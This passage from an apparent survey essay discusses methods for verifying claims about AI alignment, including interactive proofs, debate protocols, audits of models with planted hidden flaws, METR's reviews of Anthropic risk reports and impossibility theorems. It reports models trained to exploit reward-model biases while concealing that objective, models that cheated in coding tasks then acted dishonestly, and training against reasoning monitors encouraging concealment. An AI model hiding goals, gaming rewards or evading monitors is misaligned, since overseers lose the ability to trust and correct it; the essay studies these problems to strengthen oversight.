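A prover can also help a verifier check a program's answers. Suppose the developer of the parking-permit program, which has about a million possible forms, claims that an extra qualification never makes an applicant lose a permit. This claim compares forms with one another, so a random sample of unrelated forms is a weak test of it. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) gives a protocol for any property that a fast parallel computation could check from the full table of answers. Here the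 verifier would need about 1,000 answers to forms of its choice and 1,000 real forms, again ignoring constants and logarithms. It doesn't need to know beforehand which forms are common. With high probability, it rejects any program that would have to change its answers on more than 1% of real forms to have the property, but it can miss rarer exceptions.

### Why human judgement is harder to check

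In an interactive proof, a verifier with feasible computing time can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long the computer would take. This follows from the theorem IP = PSPACE, whose proof rewrites the computation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points, so a verifier that compares them at a random point, chosen from a million times *d* possibilities, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing a difference.

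Rewriting a computation this way requires its code. Claims about a model's conduct often depend on human judgements, such as whether a contract clause is fair, and nobody has the code for those. Theorists therefore treat the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the proof of IP = PSPACE fails for computations that consult an oracle. It cites a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for all such computations. If a conclusion holds only when all of 10,000 human judgements are right, the verifier has to check every one.

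Chen and colleagues get further with robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the conclusion can be wrong only if the prover has misreported more than 1% of the 10,000 judgements. Then, if the conclusion is wrong, 300 random checks have a less than 5% chance of missing every misreported judgement.

Later questions often depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover can change the questions too. The protocols therefore make the prover commit to its questions and answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Against provers with feasible computing power, the number of human judgements needed is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the computation tolerates.

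### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different solution, adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. The debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has only a small question to settle. In theory, this method can still decide any problem in PSPACE when the judge is a black box.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one that doesn't follow. The judge needs to read only the number of that step, its two inputs and its output. For a computation with about a billion steps, that comes to 33 bits, 30 of them for the step number.

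But Bob has to find the false step. Suppose *x* is the product of two large secret primes and Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use the Miller–Rabin test to show that *x* is composite, so he knows Alice is wrong about at least one range, but finding out which one requires factoring *x*. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into four again. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

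A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out a complete argument that a human could check. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that this leaves out tasks where an AI system can find a good strategy but no reasonably short argument of that kind exists. Nayebi also points out that debate needs a judge whose answers are correct and unbiased.

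### Using indistinguishability inside a debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice earns points by showing that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, in proportion to the error. Suppose one of her four subclaims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his error is only 0.25. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there will be about 0.06, so hiding flaws gains her little.

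The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, the standard that Dwork and colleagues introduced for forecasts. Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true answers, on average over the questions. This takes a multiple of Alice's own computation, but the multiple includes a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to argue in small steps. The main theorem of an earlier version contained an error, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

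Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to subclaims that Alice can't defend well enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose Alice claims that most studies in a field support some conclusion, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If most studies don't support it, at least one-sixth of all the studies (two-thirds minus one-half) are wrongly on her list, which is at least a quarter of the list. Bob can therefore pick a study from the list at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false entry, even if he doesn't know which entries are false.

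The argument's sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of that chance, which is 4 here. If each study's reliability rests on a similar argument, and so on for *d* levels, Bob exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For three levels that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. With 99 studies at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements (99³). Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

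If Alice says only 50 of the 99 studies support her, one false entry among them overturns the result, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if she is right. Li and colleagues prove that this restriction is unavoidable as long as human judgement is treated as a black box. With sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements.

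This makes debate less useful for some safety claims. A debate can settle the claim "The agent asked permission in most of its runs" with a few judgements if the majority is large. But the claim "The agent never deleted a backup" depends on every run. If Alice supports it by going through 10,000 runs one by one, the sensitivity is 10,000, and the debate saves no work over checking them all. To save work, she needs a different argument, such as that a separate program blocks every such deletion.

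Chen and colleagues point out that debate also needs two debaters of similar ability, at least one of them honest. With two copies of a misaligned model, neither may be honest. Experiments in which language models act as debaters and judges have shown some benefit for weaker judges, mostly on standard datasets.

### What the weights add

A verifier with the weights can run the model on any input, alter its activations, and look for the mechanism behind an answer. Whether this access can settle questions that no amount of prompting could is partly an open mathematical problem. Christiano considers a network with 2*n* yes-or-no inputs and *n* numerical outputs, where a catastrophe means every output is negative. If the weights are random, a given input causes a catastrophe with probability about 1/2^*n*. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs, so about 2^*n* of them should cause one. A network with no such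 input would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

Christiano conjectures that every such network has a short piece of evidence that a verifier could quickly check against the weights, and that almost no random network has evidence that would pass the same check. If he is right, any network that never causes the catastrophe has a checkable explanation for this, although somebody would still have to find it. If he is wrong, some networks are safe for reasons too complex for anybody to confirm.

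Researchers can already prove some properties of a network from its internals. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that one group used an account of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum level of accuracy, and that another proved that a small part of a network agrees with the whole over a continuous range of inputs. Both methods work only on small models so far. Auditors of large models use interpretability tools that come without proofs, so someone has to measure how often those tools detect what they are meant to detect.

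### Measuring an audit with planted flaws

The obvious way to measure an audit's power is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what the flaw is can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in a 2025 experiment, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

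An outside auditor who can only send prompts is in much the same position as the team that failed. Still, this was one flaw in one model, which isn't enough to estimate how often such audits succeed.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI agent acting as the auditor did best with black-box tools, which use only prompts and answers. The weights may still contain useful information, since the agent may have used the other tools badly. The success rate also depended on how the developers had trained the behaviour in.

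Suppose an auditor found the planted flaw in all 56 models. If the 56 results were independent, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that the auditor misses at most about 5% of such flaws. But an auditor who can find a behaviour in one model will probably find it in another. If the 56 results carry only as much information as 14 independent ones, that upper limit rises to about 19%. The verifier also needs models without planted flaws, because an auditor who reports a flaw in every model would get a perfect score on the 56 without being able to tell flawed models from sound ones.

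In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in a set of models for clinical use and had an auditing agent investigate each one three times on a limited budget. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more successful the black-box audit was, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that such audits mainly detect biases that models state, so a good score on models that talk about their biases is weak evidence that the same audit would expose a model that doesn't.

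### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Developers usually plant them with a short burst of training on a narrow topic, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace. But developers often also train the model to hide a planted flaw, which ordinary training may not do.

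A clean audit is much less informative if the audit finds natural flaws far less often than planted ones. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If the audit finds 80% of flaws of either kind, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to 2.3%. If it finds 80% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, the probability falls only to 8.6%.

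Letting flaws arise by accident would make the measurement more realistic. Li and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments later acted dishonestly in unrelated settings, without being taught to. Verifiers can also rerun an audit on older models whose faults came to light later, though this sample is biased because it contains only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

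An audit's measured success rate may also stop applying if a developer then keeps training the model until it passes. Großmann notes that monitoring a model's written reasoning can expose hidden misbehaviour, but that training the model against the monitor can encourage concealment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems came up in practice in 2026. Anthropic's August Risk Report argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined this argument in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

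In statistical terms, METR accepted the result but doubted the power of the test that produced it. It could do both because its agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and the same methods might then give an equally reassuring result when the risk is no longer low.

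METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's earlier and narrower claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For both reviews, METR saw material that the public versions left out. In 2026, some of that material led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

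### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A verifier checking one system needs much less than a procedure that works for every possible system. Several recent papers argue that no amount of better testing will help because verifying alignment is mathematically impossible, but their theorems are mostly about the general procedure.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem, a classical result about programs. Suppose a procedure could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever wipe a disk. For any program *p*, we could write an agent that runs *p* in a sandbox and wipes the disk when *p* finishes. Checking this agent with the procedure would then show whether *p* ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the procedure for detecting disk-wiping can't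 exist either.

Many particular programs are still easy to verify despite the theorem, such as one with no disk access. Melo and colleagues accept this and propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations that engineers have already proved aligned, with a guarantee that the system always stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting systems to finite hardware doesn't restore a general procedure. An exhaustive search would answer the question for any single finite system, but it can be impractically long, and no single algorithm can answer it for finite systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether its next version will still be safe.

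A system that keeps changing its behaviour can still have a lasting certificate of safety, although the paper concludes otherwise. For example, an agent might rewrite its planning code every night while a fixed 50-line program, which the agent can't alter, keeps blocking the deletion of backups. A proof about those 50 lines stays valid however much the planning changes. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor has to be as general as the system it supervises. That may be true for verifying everything the system could do, but interactive proofs let a much weaker verifier check a particular claim.

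Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for systems with a limited number of possible inputs. The proof turns any logical formula into a policy that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can decide this for every formula. An unsafe input is easy to confirm once someone finds it.

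The theorem requires the tolerated error rate to be below the smallest possible non-zero rate, although Yao says that the result also covers small error rates. If all inputs of 100 bits are equally likely, the smallest non-zero rate is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, and tolerating less than this is the same as tolerating no errors. The theorem doesn't rule out showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000, for which 3,000 random trials without an error are enough. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would look for them. This is a good reason to distrust averages, but it doesn't make every system as hard to verify as the policies in the proof.

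Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead measures difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Hasan proves that, for large enough *n*, a fixed formal system can't prove that any particular record of an AI system's behaviour both complies with a policy and has complexity above *n*. If it could, a program much shorter than *n* could search through all proofs, find the first of this kind and print the record it mentions. The record's complexity would then be below *n*, contradicting the proof.

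Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity, but the theorem only prevents the verifier from proving that a record is both compliant and highly complex. Compliance alone may be trivial to prove. For example, a log of a million random speeds between 0 and 30 km/h has very high complexity, and a one-line script can confirm that none of them exceeds 30. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof in a given formal system. If a developer's safety claim is one of these, the developer can redesign the program so that the claim has a proof.

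### Systems that come with a proof

These impossibility theorems concern verifiers that must never reject a safe system, so they don't rule out a verifier that accepts only systems that come with a proof of safety. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and a small program can do it. For example, a hospital could require every new dosing program to come with a formal proof that it never recommends more than the maximum safe dose. The hospital wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which could be a misaligned AI system. It would reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them.

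Hasan recommends a similar approach for individual decisions. A self-driving car's planner could attach to each route a proof that the car can always stop in time, and a simple checker would block any route without one. The planner can then be arbitrarily large and opaque.

The proof establishes only its formal statement, which may not match the intended property. A drug's maximum dose is a number, and stopping distance can be calculated from speed, grip and reaction time if engineers measure those correctly. But nobody has a formula for whether a doctor's advice respected a patient's wishes, so the hospital still needs people to judge particular cases, perhaps with the help of a debate. Großmann accepts that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but sees little prospect of a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use.
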